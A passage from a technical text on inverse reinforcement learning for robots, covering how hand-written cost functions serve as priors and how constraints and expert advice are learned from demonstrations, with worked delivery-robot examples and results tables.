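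They also found that the ranking of design choices changed when the demonstrations came from people instead of trained agents. Finn and colleagues' ablation used only artificial demonstrations, so there is reason to be cautious about its results. A more recent robot study, *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), reports that spectral normalisation seemed to make training more stable. Weight decay, used only on the real robot, also seemed to help there, but the study didn't test all of these choices for statistical significance.

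## Starting from a hand-written cost function

Many robots have a cost function that an engineer wrote before anyone recorded a demonstration. It may be crude, but it assigns a cost to everything the sensors detect, including stairs that no demonstration goes near. Penalties on how cost varies along a path can't provide this coverage. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, trained a neural network to reproduce such a function and then refined the network with recorded driving.

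Their vehicle was a modified golf cart that drove along walkways and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. Laser scanners measured the surroundings, and a program divided the ground into cells. The hand-written function marked a cell as an obstacle if the laser points in it covered too large a range of heights. It then widened every obstacle by the size of the vehicle so that a planner could treat the vehicle as a point.

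### Maximum-entropy deep IRL

The refinement step uses a method from Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps the maximum-entropy model but replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which reads the measurements and gives each cell s a reward r(s). For one demonstrated path τ, the log probability is

log P(τ) = Σ_s μ_τ(s) r(s) − log Z,

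where μ_τ(s) is the number of times the path visits cell s, and Z adds up the exponential of total reward over all possible paths. Differentiating log Z with respect to r(s) gives the average number of visits to s over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. Write μ_D(s) for the demonstrated visits and E[μ(s)] for this average. The gradient for the network's parameters θ is then

Σ_s (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

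The first factor raises the reward of cells that people visit more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of cells they visit less often. The second comes from ordinary backpropagation and measures how each parameter affects the network's output.

1. The network turns a laser scan into a map of rewards.
2. A planner computes the soft action values for that map and the policy that follows from them.
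3. Running the policy forward from the starting cell gives the expected visits E[μ(s)].
4. The learner subtracts these from the demonstrated visits and passes the difference back through the network.

At the delivery robot's fork, people took the pavement 90% of the time. If the current network makes both routes equally likely, each cell only on the pavement route gets an error of +0.4, each grass cell gets −0.4, and each cell on neither route gets zero.

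*Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (Wulfmeier, 2018) compares the method with Gaussian process IRL on small grids. On the coloured-object grid that Levine and colleagues had used, the network needed slightly more demonstrations to match the Gaussian process. On another grid, where the reward depended on how many cells in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood had a particular colour, the network needed fewer demonstrations because the Gaussian process's measure of similarity didn't suit a reward based on counting. The network's running time after training doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, which matters for a dataset as large as the one from Milton Keynes.

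### Why most of the map gets no feedback

Thirteen people drove the cart more than 120 km over a year. The team cut the recordings into over 25,000 demonstrations of 12 to 15 metres each. Consecutive demonstrations overlap by about half, so each adds only about 5 metres of new driving.

Each laser scan covers a 25 × 25 metre square divided into 10,000 cells. A straight path of 12 metres crosses about 48 of them. The planner's expected visits spread over more cells but concentrate around the same route because the planner has the same start and destination as the driver. Elsewhere, the driver's and planner's visit counts are both close to zero, so the data provide almost no feedback on the costs there.

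The network still assigns those cells a cost, based on their similarity to cells near driven paths. This works badly at a distance because laser points are sparser there, so the same bollard looks different from 12 metres than from 3. As a result, the learned maps had noisy areas and false obstacles away from the paths.

A network trained only on demonstrations could still outperform the hand-written function. *Watch This* (2016) compared the two on the Milton Keynes data, and Wulfmeier gives the figures. The researchers set the network's threshold so that it accepted no path in their validation set that led to a collision. At that setting, the best network wrongly rejected 20.6% of drivable paths, while the hand-written function rejected 44.1%.

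### Copying the rules before learning from drivers

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner added a first training stage in which the network learns to predict the hand-written function's cost for every cell. A program can generate these costs for any scan without manual labelling, and the network gets feedback on all 10,000 cells. The second stage trains the network further on the demonstrations, using maximum-entropy deep IRL.

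Wulfmeier explains that the team used lower learning rates in the second stage and stopped it early, partly to keep the demonstrations from overriding the prior knowledge. They chose when to stop by measuring performance on a random 5% of the training data. Because neighbouring demonstrations overlap, many of these held-out paths probably covered ground the network had already trained on, so the check may have detected overfitting late.

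The table shows how well each function predicted human driving. The negative log-likelihood is lower when the function makes the drivers' paths more probable. The modified Hausdorff distance is lower when paths sampled from the model lie closer to the drivers' paths.

| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 56.40 | 0.286 |
| Learned from a random start | 47.54 | 0.218 |
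| Learned after pretraining on the hand-written map | 46.77 | 0.182 |

Pretraining reduced the distance by about 17% compared with a random start, but reduced the negative log-likelihood by less than 2%. If the likelihood figures are averages per path, that reduction still makes a typical path about twice as probable. Wulfmeier and colleagues give one figure for each method, with no error bars or repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The gap between the hand-written function and the learned ones is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the scale of the hand-written costs, and they don't explain how they chose that scale.

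A cost function can predict human driving well and still fail to recognise danger, so the team also used each function to classify paths as drivable or not. The drivable examples came from human driving. For the undrivable examples, the researchers used the laser scans and camera images to mark out an equal number of artificial collision paths. Precision is the share of accepted paths that are drivable, and recall is the share of drivable paths that the function accepts.

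The hand-written function had high precision but low recall, so it was safe but often left the vehicle with no permitted route. With pretraining, the learned function was clearly more precise than with a random start. It was nearly as precise as the hand-written function and accepted far more of the drivable paths. These results appear only as curves, and the collision paths include only hazards the researchers thought to mark.

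### Which mistakes the demonstrations can correct

The height rule makes several systematic mistakes.

| Situation | What goes wrong with the height rule |
|---|---|
| Slope | Heights within a cell vary enough to exceed the threshold, so the slope looks like an obstacle |
| Underpass | The laser hits both floor and ceiling, which also looks like a large range of heights |
| Stairs | The height range in one cell can stay below the threshold, so the stairs look drivable |
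| Bollards | Widening them slightly too much closes the gap between them |
| Grass | It can look much like a path to the laser, although the cart should stay off it |

Wulfmeier and colleagues report that the refined network learned that slopes are drivable and stairs aren't, widened obstacles only as far as necessary, and handled underpasses more accurately. The evidence is a set of example maps, so it shows that these corrections can happen but not how often. *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, the team's later journal article, makes the same claims about stairs, slopes and underpasses. It describes a dataset of the same size collected over a year, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

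Training could correct opposite mistakes in the rules because the gradient depends on the difference between demonstrated and expected visits. The rules mark a slope as an obstacle, so the planner avoids it. When drivers go up it anyway, the demonstrated visits exceed the expected ones and training lowers the cost. The rules give stairs a low cost, so the planner is likely to use them if they offer a shortcut. Drivers don't use them, so training raises the cost.

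Suppose the delivery robot starts with a stair weight of zero, and people now demonstrate at a site where the stairs are an option. The pavement costs 10 and the shortcut, with three stair cells, costs 4, so the model assigns a probability of 99.8% to taking the stairs. If everyone takes the pavement, each stair cell gets an error of almost −1, and its cost rises quickly. Once the stair weight reaches 5, both the probability of taking the stairs and the error are close to zero.

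Demonstrations can correct a rule that is too cautious only if a demonstrator crosses the feature it covers, and one that is too permissive only if the planner would have used that feature during training.

Refinement can also replace good knowledge with bad. All the learned maps, including the pretrained one, showed obstacles beyond about 13 metres, the length of the demonstrations. The planner sometimes explored past that distance, but the recorded paths never went further, so training raised the cost of distant ground regardless of what was there. Wulfmeier and colleagues see this as a way to limit how far the vehicle relies on its sensors. But because of where the team cut the recordings, training also erased the hand-written function's correct costs for distant ground.

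Pretraining could make some errors harder to remove. When one scanner's angle was off by one degree, the hand-written function detected false obstacles and rejected 97.1% of drivable paths. Wulfmeier reports that a network trained on the miscalibrated data without pretraining rejected 52.5%. A pretrained network would first learn to reproduce the false obstacles, and the demonstrations would do little to correct those far from any driven path. The thesis reports no test of pretraining with miscalibrated data.

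### Starting point, penalty or fixed base

An engineer can use the same hand-written function in three ways. It can provide the starting values for training, as was done in Milton Keynes. It can be the target of a penalty that grows as the learned cost moves away from it. Or it can stay fixed while the learner adds a residual to it.

Suppose the delivery robot's old planner has a grass weight of 3, and the robot learns from the original ten choices, whose best-fitting weight is 1.55.

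| Use of the old weight | Learned grass weight |
|---|---|
| Starting point, after 5 training steps | 2.03 |
| Starting point, after 10 training steps | 1.56 |
| Penalty of (w_G − 3)² / (2 × 0.5²) | 2.11 |
| Fixed base plus a correction δ, with a penalty of abs(δ) | 1.63 |
| Fixed base plus a correction δ, with a penalty of 4 × abs(δ) | 3.00 |

The first two rows use gradient steps of size 0.05. They show that an initialisation acts as a prior only while training is incomplete, so its strength depends on the step size and on when the engineer stops. The penalty in the third row has the same effect however long training lasts. It is the normal prior from the site manager example, and it gives the same MAP estimate. In the last row, the penalty is so strong that ten choices aren't enough to produce any correction.

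In a weighted sum, w_S keeps its starting value if no demonstration involves stairs. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because the same parameters affect many cells. Suppose a network scores each cell as k times its roughness, which is 1 for grass and 3 for stairs. With k = 3, it reproduces an old map's costs of 3 for grass and 9 for stairs. Training on the grass choices lowers k to 1.55, which reduces the cost of stairs to 4.65 even though no demonstration involved them. Initialising the network to match the old map wouldn't resist this change, but a penalty for differing from the old map on stair cells would.

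Wulfmeier suggests adding a reconstruction loss to the IRL loss and training on extra scans without a driven path. If the network has to reconstruct the hand-written map, this amounts to the penalty approach. The network would then get feedback on areas away from the demonstrated paths throughout training, instead of only at the start.

Putting a squared penalty on a residual is mathematically the same as penalising the squared distance from the old function, because the residual is the difference between the new function and the old one. The advantages of a residual are mostly practical. The old function can stay a program instead of being converted into a network, and an engineer can inspect the corrections separately. Wulfmeier and colleagues, who were already working on this approach in 2016, point out that the learned part then only has to cover what the expert didn't consider.

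### The travel-time baseline in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which Wulfmeier also worked on, combines an initialisation with learned corrections. The existing baseline scored a route by its predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers received these penalties as a finished formula and couldn't see all the features behind it.

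Every model was fine-tuned from the hand-written cost function. The weighted sums and neural networks started within 2% of this baseline. Another component added a separate correction for each road segment. Each correction started at zero and had a penalty on its absolute value, so it stayed at zero if no demonstration affected that segment.

The study also introduced a behaviour model between the two common ones. It assumes that people choose noisily for the next H steps, taking later options into account, and then follow the best route. The model is the same as the action softmax when H = 1 and the maximum-entropy model when H has no limit. Setting H to 10 gave the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy model.

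The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas. The learned rows use the new behaviour model. A route counts as correct only if it matches the traveller's route exactly.

| Scoring function | Correct routes, cars | Correct routes, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time alone | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Corrections to individual road segments | 49.3% | 54.1% |
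| Network plus segment corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The hand-tuned penalties helped cars but slightly reduced exact matches for two-wheelers, although they increased the average overlap with those travellers' routes. The segment corrections contributed more than the network. In the worldwide test for cars, the full system raised accuracy from 42.8% to 49.6%, the relative improvement of about 16% that Rawat and Rust cite.

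Large corrections also helped the researchers find errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate, but the gate was never closed, and the learned correction cancelled the unjustified cost. In Spokane, a road that the map wrongly listed as drivable got a large negative correction. An engineer could look for similar mistakes by sorting the corrections by size, which would be much harder if they were built into a single network.

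The study doesn't compare fine-tuning from the baseline with starting from random values, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hand-written knowledge. With 110 million training trips, that knowledge may have helped little on busy roads. The paper lists including human domain knowledge as future work and cites the Milton Keynes experiments.

### Learning only what the old system gets wrong

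Sometimes the existing system is a trained policy whose reward function nobody has. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, show how to learn a residual reward in this case. A person watches the robot and takes over whenever it does something they don't want. The method assumes that the person's reward is

r_expert = r + θ_R · f_R,

where r is the old policy's unknown reward, f_R is a list of features on which the person and the old policy may disagree, and θ_R holds their weights.

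The method learns θ_R by comparing the total of each feature while the person is in control with the total expected under the current policy. If the person stays closer to the right-hand lane than the policy does, the weight on that lane rises. The unknown reward r doesn't appear in this comparison because it doesn't depend on θ_R.

The robot must then find a policy for r + θ_R · f_R without knowing r, which it can do using the old policy's action probabilities, π(a | s). As in Fu and colleagues' derivation, log π(a | s) equals the old reward plus a shaping term if the old policy follows the soft-value model with β = 1 and each action has only one possible outcome. The robot can therefore plan with log π in place of r and add the residual, θ_R · f_R. When outcomes are random, this also works as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

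At the delivery robot's fork, an old policy that takes the pavement 90% of the time has log odds of 2.2 for the pavement. If a person's interventions show that each grass cell should cost 0.5 more, the four cells add 2 to the log odds. The new policy therefore takes the pavement 98.5% of the time, and we can calculate this without knowing the old grass weight.

The full procedure alternates between supervised runs and updates in a simulator, and stops once the person intervenes rarely enough. It also treats the early part of each stretch without an intervention as a demonstration, on the assumption that the person was satisfied with it.

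Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving, where the person wanted the car to keep to the right-hand lane, and on a robot arm that had to push a wine bottle near its base so it wouldn't fall over. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL that learned the whole reward, starting from either the old policy or a random one. The table shows how many time steps of expert control each method needed before the expert was in control less than 5% of the time. The figures for simulated experts include 95% confidence intervals from eight runs, and those for human experts are averages of three trials.

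| Task and expert | Residual reward | Whole reward, from old policy | Whole reward, from random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated expert | 2,252 ± 408 | 4,330 ± 1,255 | 4,363 ± 1,266 |
| Bottle, simulated expert | 2,342 ± 424 | 2,976 ± 933 | 5,298 ± 2,000 |
| Highway, human | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | 564 | 879 |

The residual method had the lowest average in every row. Its advantage over starting from the old policy is clear for the simulated highway, but the intervals overlap for the simulated bottle task. In the bottle task, the intervention rate of the learner that started from the old policy rose after the first round of training to that of the learner with a random start. This is direct evidence that the effect of an initialisation can fade quickly, although here the initialisation was for a policy, not a cost function.

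The simulated tasks suited the method unusually well, because the expert's reward was exactly the old reward plus one extra term. Chen and colleagues also define the residual's features as those on which the expert and the old policy differ. Knowing these features gives the learner useful domain knowledge, whereas a learner that recovers the whole reward must estimate every weight. In practice, an engineer might have to guess which features to include. The method also needs a simulator and an old policy whose action probabilities reflect its reward.

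### A prior over behaviour

Syed and Schapire (2012), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, use a hand-written reward to set a prior over the demonstrator's policy. The engineer writes a rough MDP of the task, and the value of a policy in that MDP becomes its log prior probability, up to a constant. Policies with higher value in the MDP are more probable, but the demonstrator doesn't have to follow the best one.

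Suppose the rough model gives the pavement a cost of 10 and the grass shortcut a cost of 18. A policy that takes the pavement with probability p has a value of 8p − 18. Adding this to the log likelihood of the ten choices gives

9 log p + log(1 − p) + 8p,

leaving out the constant. The maximum is at p = 0.943, slightly above the 0.9 that people demonstrated. Doubling the costs in the rough model would double the strength of the prior.

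If a site has stairs, the engineer could give them a high cost in the rough model, and the prior would then favour policies that avoid stairs, even without a demonstration. Syed and Schapire give an algorithm that converges to a stationary point of the log posterior, which may be only a local maximum. They report that in their experiments the prior sped up learning and improved on similar earlier methods.

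The result is a policy, not a reward function. If the delivery company opens a new site, the engineer can reuse the rough model there, but what the robot learned from the ten choices applies only to the old fork.

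## Imposing rules and advice as constraints

A site manager who says that no robot may ever enter the loading bay wants a hard constraint. If entering only had a high cost, a delivery robot would still drive through the bay to avoid a long enough detour.

Researchers usually add constraints to an MDP by giving each state-action pair a second score, the constraint cost c(s, a), and setting a budget for its expected total. For example, entering the bay might have a constraint cost of 1, and everything else 0. A budget of zero makes this a hard constraint that forbids any trip from entering the bay, while a budget of 0.1 makes it a soft constraint that allows an average of at most one entry per ten trips.

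Constrained IRL can learn the reward from people who follow known rules. When the reward is known but the rules are not, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) can infer the rules from demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that ICRL methods usually take the reward as given because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations.

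### Learning a reward around known rules

Suppose the demonstration site also has a route of length 4 through the loading bay, which the manager has closed to everyone. People again take the pavement nine times and the grass once. A learner without information about the closure treats the bay as the shortest available route, even though nobody took it. If the grass weight is the only unknown, the likelihood is highest when the grass route has a probability of 10% among the three routes, which gives w_G = 0.05. The model assigns most of the probability to the bay, so the grass weight must be close to zero for the grass route to reach 10%. Once the engineer removes the bay from the set of routes, the estimate returns to 1.55.

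Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the general problem as

min over r, max over allowed μ of [r · (μ − μ_E) − f(μ)].

Here μ and μ_E are the discounted visit frequencies of a policy and of the demonstrators, as in Ho and Ermon's analysis, and r · μ is the policy's expected reward. The function f is a convex regulariser, usually the negative entropy, which makes the modelled behaviour noisy. The inner maximisation finds the best behaviour that obeys the rules for a given candidate reward. The outer minimisation finds the reward under which that behaviour has the smallest advantage over the demonstrators. If some permitted reward makes the demonstrators optimal, the solutions are exactly the permitted rewards that do so.

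An engineer can solve this with the maximum-entropy procedure that Wulfmeier and colleagues used, which adjusts the reward until expected visits match those in the demonstrations. The only change is that the planner must stay within every budget, so the learned reward no longer has to account for why people obeyed the rules.

### What a binding rule hides

People who are following a rule reveal less about what they want. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a single state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. Under the softmax model with β = 1, an unconstrained demonstrator would take the second action 88% of the time, but a rule limits that action to 75%, so the demonstrator takes it exactly 75% of the time.

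A learner that ignores the rule's 75% limit infers a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. A learner that knows the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10, because a demonstrator with a stronger preference would also stop at the limit. The true difference is 2, which satisfies this bound. At a new site without the rule, a robot that uses 1.10 will take the second action 75% of the time instead of 88%.

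The same thing happens in the general case. With entropy regularisation and β = 1, the rewards consistent with the demonstrators' policy π_E are

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + shaping term + Σ_i ξ_i c_i(s, a),

where the sum covers the constraints whose budgets the demonstrators have used up, and each ξ_i can be any number from zero upwards. Without such a constraint, only the shaping term is undetermined. Each binding constraint adds another direction in which the reward can change without affecting the behaviour.

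In the delivery robot example, suppose the site had a rule that people may cross the grass on at most one trip in ten. The nine-to-one record of choices would then fit every grass weight up to 1.55 equally well, including negative weights, which would mean that people enjoy walking on grass. The likelihood falls only above 1.55, where people would cross less often than the rule allows. With a normal prior centred on 1, the MAP estimate would stay at 1. A prior centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would still give 2.11, because the rule doesn't bind at that value.

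Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward works for all small changes in the transition probabilities and for every choice of budgets only if the data determine it up to a constant. A reward that is a weighted sum of known features is guaranteed to be recovered exactly if no nonzero weighted sum of those features equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition with a matrix calculation. The robot's grass weight does not meet it, because the number of grass cells is both a feature of the reward and the cost limited by the rule. A few demonstrations at a site without the rule would resolve the ambiguity.

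### Inferring the rules that demonstrators follow

ICRL reverses the roles of the reward and the rules by taking the reward as known and learning the rules from demonstrations. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) argue in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that engineers can often write down the task, such as reaching a destination quickly, but struggle to list everything the robot shouldn't do on the way. They see the known task reward as a principled form of prior knowledge, and contrast it with regularisers such as those of Finn and colleagues.

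Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method starts with the maximum-entropy model and a known reward, then searches for the forbidden states or actions that would make the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding a state removes every path through it, and the remaining paths share the probability that those paths had. If the removed paths had a total probability of p, each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much total probability as possible without removing any demonstrated path.

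Suppose the robot has the correct value of w_G, 1.55, but no information that the bay is closed. The bay route costs 4, the pavement 10 and the grass route 12.2, so the model predicts that 99.7% of people will use the bay. Since nobody does, forbidding the bay makes each demonstration about 364 times as probable. Nobody took a roundabout route of length 20 either, but forbidding that as well would raise the probabilities by only 0.004%. The method infers a rule against using the bay because people avoided it even though it had the lowest cost.

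Forbidding every unvisited state would maximise the likelihood, but it would leave the robot able to do only what people had already done. The method therefore adds constraints greedily, beginning with the most useful one. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

log(probability of the removed paths) − α × (number of constraints),

subject to keeping every demonstration. The second term expresses a belief that most things are permitted, much as a sparse prior expresses a belief that most rewards are zero.

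### Learning forbidden regions with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's method requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output between 0 and 1 estimates whether an action is permitted. A path's score is the product of ζ over its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole path. The method alternates between training a policy and training this network.

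1. Train a policy to earn the known reward while keeping its expected constraint cost very low.
2. Sample paths from the policy.
3. Raise ζ on the demonstrated steps and lower it on the policy's steps.
4. Repeat the third step a few times, reweighting the old samples to account for changes in ζ, and stop if the implied policy has moved too far from the one that produced them.

A regulariser pulls ζ towards 1, so the network forbids a region only if this helps to explain the demonstrations.

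One test used a track where an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile. The designers wanted it to complete laps, but an unconstrained agent earned more by moving back and forth on one tile. The other two tests used simulated walking robots, including a four-legged ant with 113 state variables, that were forbidden to move back past a certain line. The method reached the expert's level in all three tests, as did an adversarial baseline that added the logarithm of a classifier's output to the known reward. A plain classifier trained to separate expert paths from those of an unconstrained agent did much worse.

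The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the ant's constraints to two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Only agents using the new method's constraints reached expert-level performance. With either baseline's constraints, agents broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints, which suggests that the baselines' constraints were far too restrictive. For the point robot, the researchers first retrained the constraint network on position alone, so they supplied the knowledge that the rule didn't depend on the ant's joints.

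The true rule for these robots was a single boundary line, so the experiments don't show how well the method learns complicated rules. The method also learns only rules about individual states and actions, so it can't directly learn a rule about order such as "ring the bell before opening the gate", where neither action is wrong by itself. Temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", can express this rule as "don't open the gate until the bell has rung". An engineer can turn it into a ban on one state and action by recording in the state whether the bell has rung, much as Topper and colleagues' reward machines record whether the robot has the parcel. Liu and colleagues describe using a network such as a transformer to score the whole path instead.

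### Rules that hold on average

A hard constraint can be impossible to satisfy when outcomes are random, because a robot on an icy path always has some chance of sliding onto the grass. It also can't explain a rule that people sometimes break. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, therefore learn a constraint with a budget that the demonstrators meet on average, such as using no more than 3 units of energy per trip. The reward is again known, and the method alternates between two steps:

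1. Find the policy with the highest reward that stays within the budget under the current constraint function, and add it to a collection.
2. Change the constraint function so that the policies in the collection have higher constraint costs, while the demonstrators' average stays within the budget.

Each round raises the cost of the policies found so far, until the best remaining policy behaves like the demonstrators. Gaurav and colleagues prove this for an idealised version, assuming that no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's. The practical version mixes the collected policies, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. It also gives less weight to paths that resemble the demonstrations, because otherwise the second step would both raise and lower the cost of the same states.

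The table compares this method with Anwar and colleagues' hard-constraint method and an adversarial baseline. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true constraint functions. Behaviour mismatch measures how much the learner's visits to states and actions differ from the expert's. Lower is better for both, and the figures are averages over five runs. In the cart-pole tasks, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart.

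| Task | Constraint error: adversarial / hard / soft | Behaviour mismatch: adversarial / hard / soft |
|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 / 0.11 / 0.08 | 1.76 / 1.73 / 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.04 | 1.29 / 2.15 / 1.26 |
| Cart-pole, move right | 0.12 / 0.21 / 0.02 | 1.80 / 12.32 / 1.63 |
| Cart-pole, middle | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.08 | 7.23 / 13.21 / 3.04 |

The soft-constraint method learned the most accurate constraints in every task. It is less certain that it produced better behaviour, because in two tasks the difference from the adversarial baseline is much smaller than the variation between runs. Gaurav and colleagues also kept most of the original settings for the hard-constraint method, and acknowledge that it may need more careful tuning for each task.

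All of these methods rely on the known reward being right. Suppose an engineer tells the robot that people care only about length. The softmax model then predicts that 98% of people will take the grass shortcut at the original fork, but only one in ten did. A hard-constraint method can't forbid the grass, because one demonstration crosses it. A soft-constraint method could infer a quota of one crossing in ten trips, but a grass weight of 1.55 with no quota explains the choices equally well. At a site where the grass route has a cost of 10.2 under that weight and the pavement is 24 long, a robot that learned the weight would nearly always cross the grass, while one that learned the quota would still cross only once in ten trips.

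Gaurav and colleagues expect a similar problem with imperfect demonstrators. If someone takes the long way round out of habit, their method would probably learn a constraint that makes the habit look optimal.

### A penalty must change when the rewards do

Liu and colleagues use two paths to show what goes wrong with the seemingly simpler approach of learning a large penalty for entering the bay and using an ordinary planner. The shorter path passes through a state that the other avoids, and earns a reward of 10, while the other earns 9. The demonstrators always take the path worth 9. The learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by giving it a penalty slightly larger than 1, such as 1.5, which reduces the shorter path's reward to 8.5.

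In a new environment, the path that avoids the state earns only 8. The penalised path still earns 8.5, so an agent with the learned penalty now goes through the state, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it. The penalty would have to exceed 2 to keep the agent out. The demonstrations showed only that it was more than 1, because people had given up just 1 unit of reward to avoid the state.

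A penalty larger than anything the robot could gain by entering the state would also keep it out, as long as outcomes are certain. But the engineer would have to supply the size of that penalty, because it can't be learned from the demonstrations. If people avoid the state only because it is unpleasant, they may well accept it when the alternative gets worse, and a penalty then predicts their behaviour better than a constraint does.

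For a soft constraint, the right penalty depends on how much people want to take the restricted action. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's one-state example, subtracting 0.90 from the second action's reward has the same effect as the 75% limit, because it cuts the reward difference from 2 to 1.10. If the true difference were 3, the same limit would require a penalty of 1.90. Liu and colleagues note that learning a combined reward makes training more stable, but that extracting the constraint from it requires finding the right multiplier, which amounts to solving the constrained problem.

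Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that when perfectly rational demonstrators share constraints but have different rewards, there may be no single penalty that works for all of them. Suppose one person gains 2 by crossing the grass and another gains 5, and a rule limits both to one crossing in ten trips. Each will use the full allowance. For a penalty to make an optimal agent cross on only some trips, it must exactly cancel the gain from crossing, so it must be 2 for the first person and 5 for the second. Even with the right penalty, crossing every time is just as good as crossing once in ten trips, so an agent that maximises the penalised reward may break the rule.

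### Safe sets when nobody knows the reward

Demonstrators often have different goals that the engineer doesn't know. Drivers at a junction may want to turn left or right, but they all try not to crash. Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, learns the shared constraints without knowing each demonstrator's reward. It assumes that every demonstrator behaves safely and that each constraint limits a weighted sum of known features.

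Suppose one group crosses an average of 4 grass cells and no cobbled cells per trip, and another crosses an average of no grass cells and 6 cobbled cells. If both groups satisfy every constraint, so does any mixture of their behaviour, such as an even mix, which averages 2 grass cells and 3 cobbled cells. CoCoRL collects all these mixtures into a safe set, the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature averages. For a new task, a planner looks for the highest-reward policy whose feature averages lie in this set.

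Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set that is certain to be safe without further assumptions. It can be very conservative. In the example, it excludes a trip with no grass and no cobbles because the method can't rule out a constraint that requires a minimum amount of one or the other. An engineer who knows that fewer cobbles can never make a trip less safe could add such trips to the set.

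CoCoRL also treats the unseen stairs differently from ICRL. At a site without stairs, Scobee and Sastry's method does not forbid them, because no likely path uses them. If CoCoRL's features include stair cells, the robot will avoid stairs everywhere, because every demonstration has a stair count of zero and so does every mixture of demonstrations. For the same reason, it would also avoid a harmless ramp.

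The researchers first tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They compared it with three methods based on IRL, one of which knew the demonstrators' rewards. Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies. An idealised imitation method, which stored the demonstrators' policies and chose the best one for each new task, matched CoCoRL until the transition probabilities changed, then became unsafe. A stored policy can produce different feature averages in a new environment, whereas CoCoRL plans again and checks the new averages.

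In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It also had to handle much more aggressive traffic than in the demonstrations. Its policies remained safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. Some of this safety came from the car standing still before the junction, earning nothing, when the planner couldn't find a policy in the safe set.

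### Advice as constraints on the learned reward

The constraints so far restrict what the robot may do. An expert can also restrict the reward function itself by saying which choices it should favour. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, let an expert mark some actions in a state as preferred and others as ones to avoid. Each piece of advice becomes a constraint,

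Q(s, preferred) − Q(s, avoided) ≥ ζ + δ.

Here Q is the action value under the demonstrators' policy, ζ is a margin that the learner tries to increase, and δ is a number that the expert sets to make the advice stricter or more lenient. Because the policy is fixed, Q is linear in the rewards, and a linear program can find the rewards that maximise

−Σ abs(r_i) + λ_t Σ ξ_i + λ_a Σ ζ_j.

The first term favours sparse rewards, as a Laplace prior does. Each ξ_i is the margin by which the demonstrated action in state i beats the alternatives, and λ_t and λ_a weight the demonstrations and the advice. Experts can also compare states by long-run value or immediate reward.

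Kunapuli and colleagues describe ζ as a slack variable that softens the advice, but their program requires it to be zero or positive. With δ = 0, the preferred action must therefore be at least as good as the avoided one. The demonstrations do have slack, because ξ_i can be negative when they contradict the advice. To let the learner violate advice, the expert must set δ below zero or drop the requirement that ζ be zero or positive.

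Suppose the manager says the robot should prefer the pavement to the stairs. The pavement costs 10 and the shortcut costs 4 + 3w_S, so the constraint is 3w_S − 6 ≥ ζ + δ. With δ = 0, the smallest permitted stair weight is 2, which leaves the two routes tied. With δ = 3, the smallest weight is 3, and the robot stays on the pavement. With δ = −3, a weight of 1 is enough, and the robot may take the stairs despite the advice. The manager never has to estimate w_S, but δ and λ_a then determine its size. In a linear program with an absolute penalty on w_S, each extra unit of w_S lowers the objective by 1 through the penalty and raises it by 3λ_a. The weight therefore stays at its minimum if λ_a is below 1/3 and jumps to the largest permitted value if λ_a is above it.

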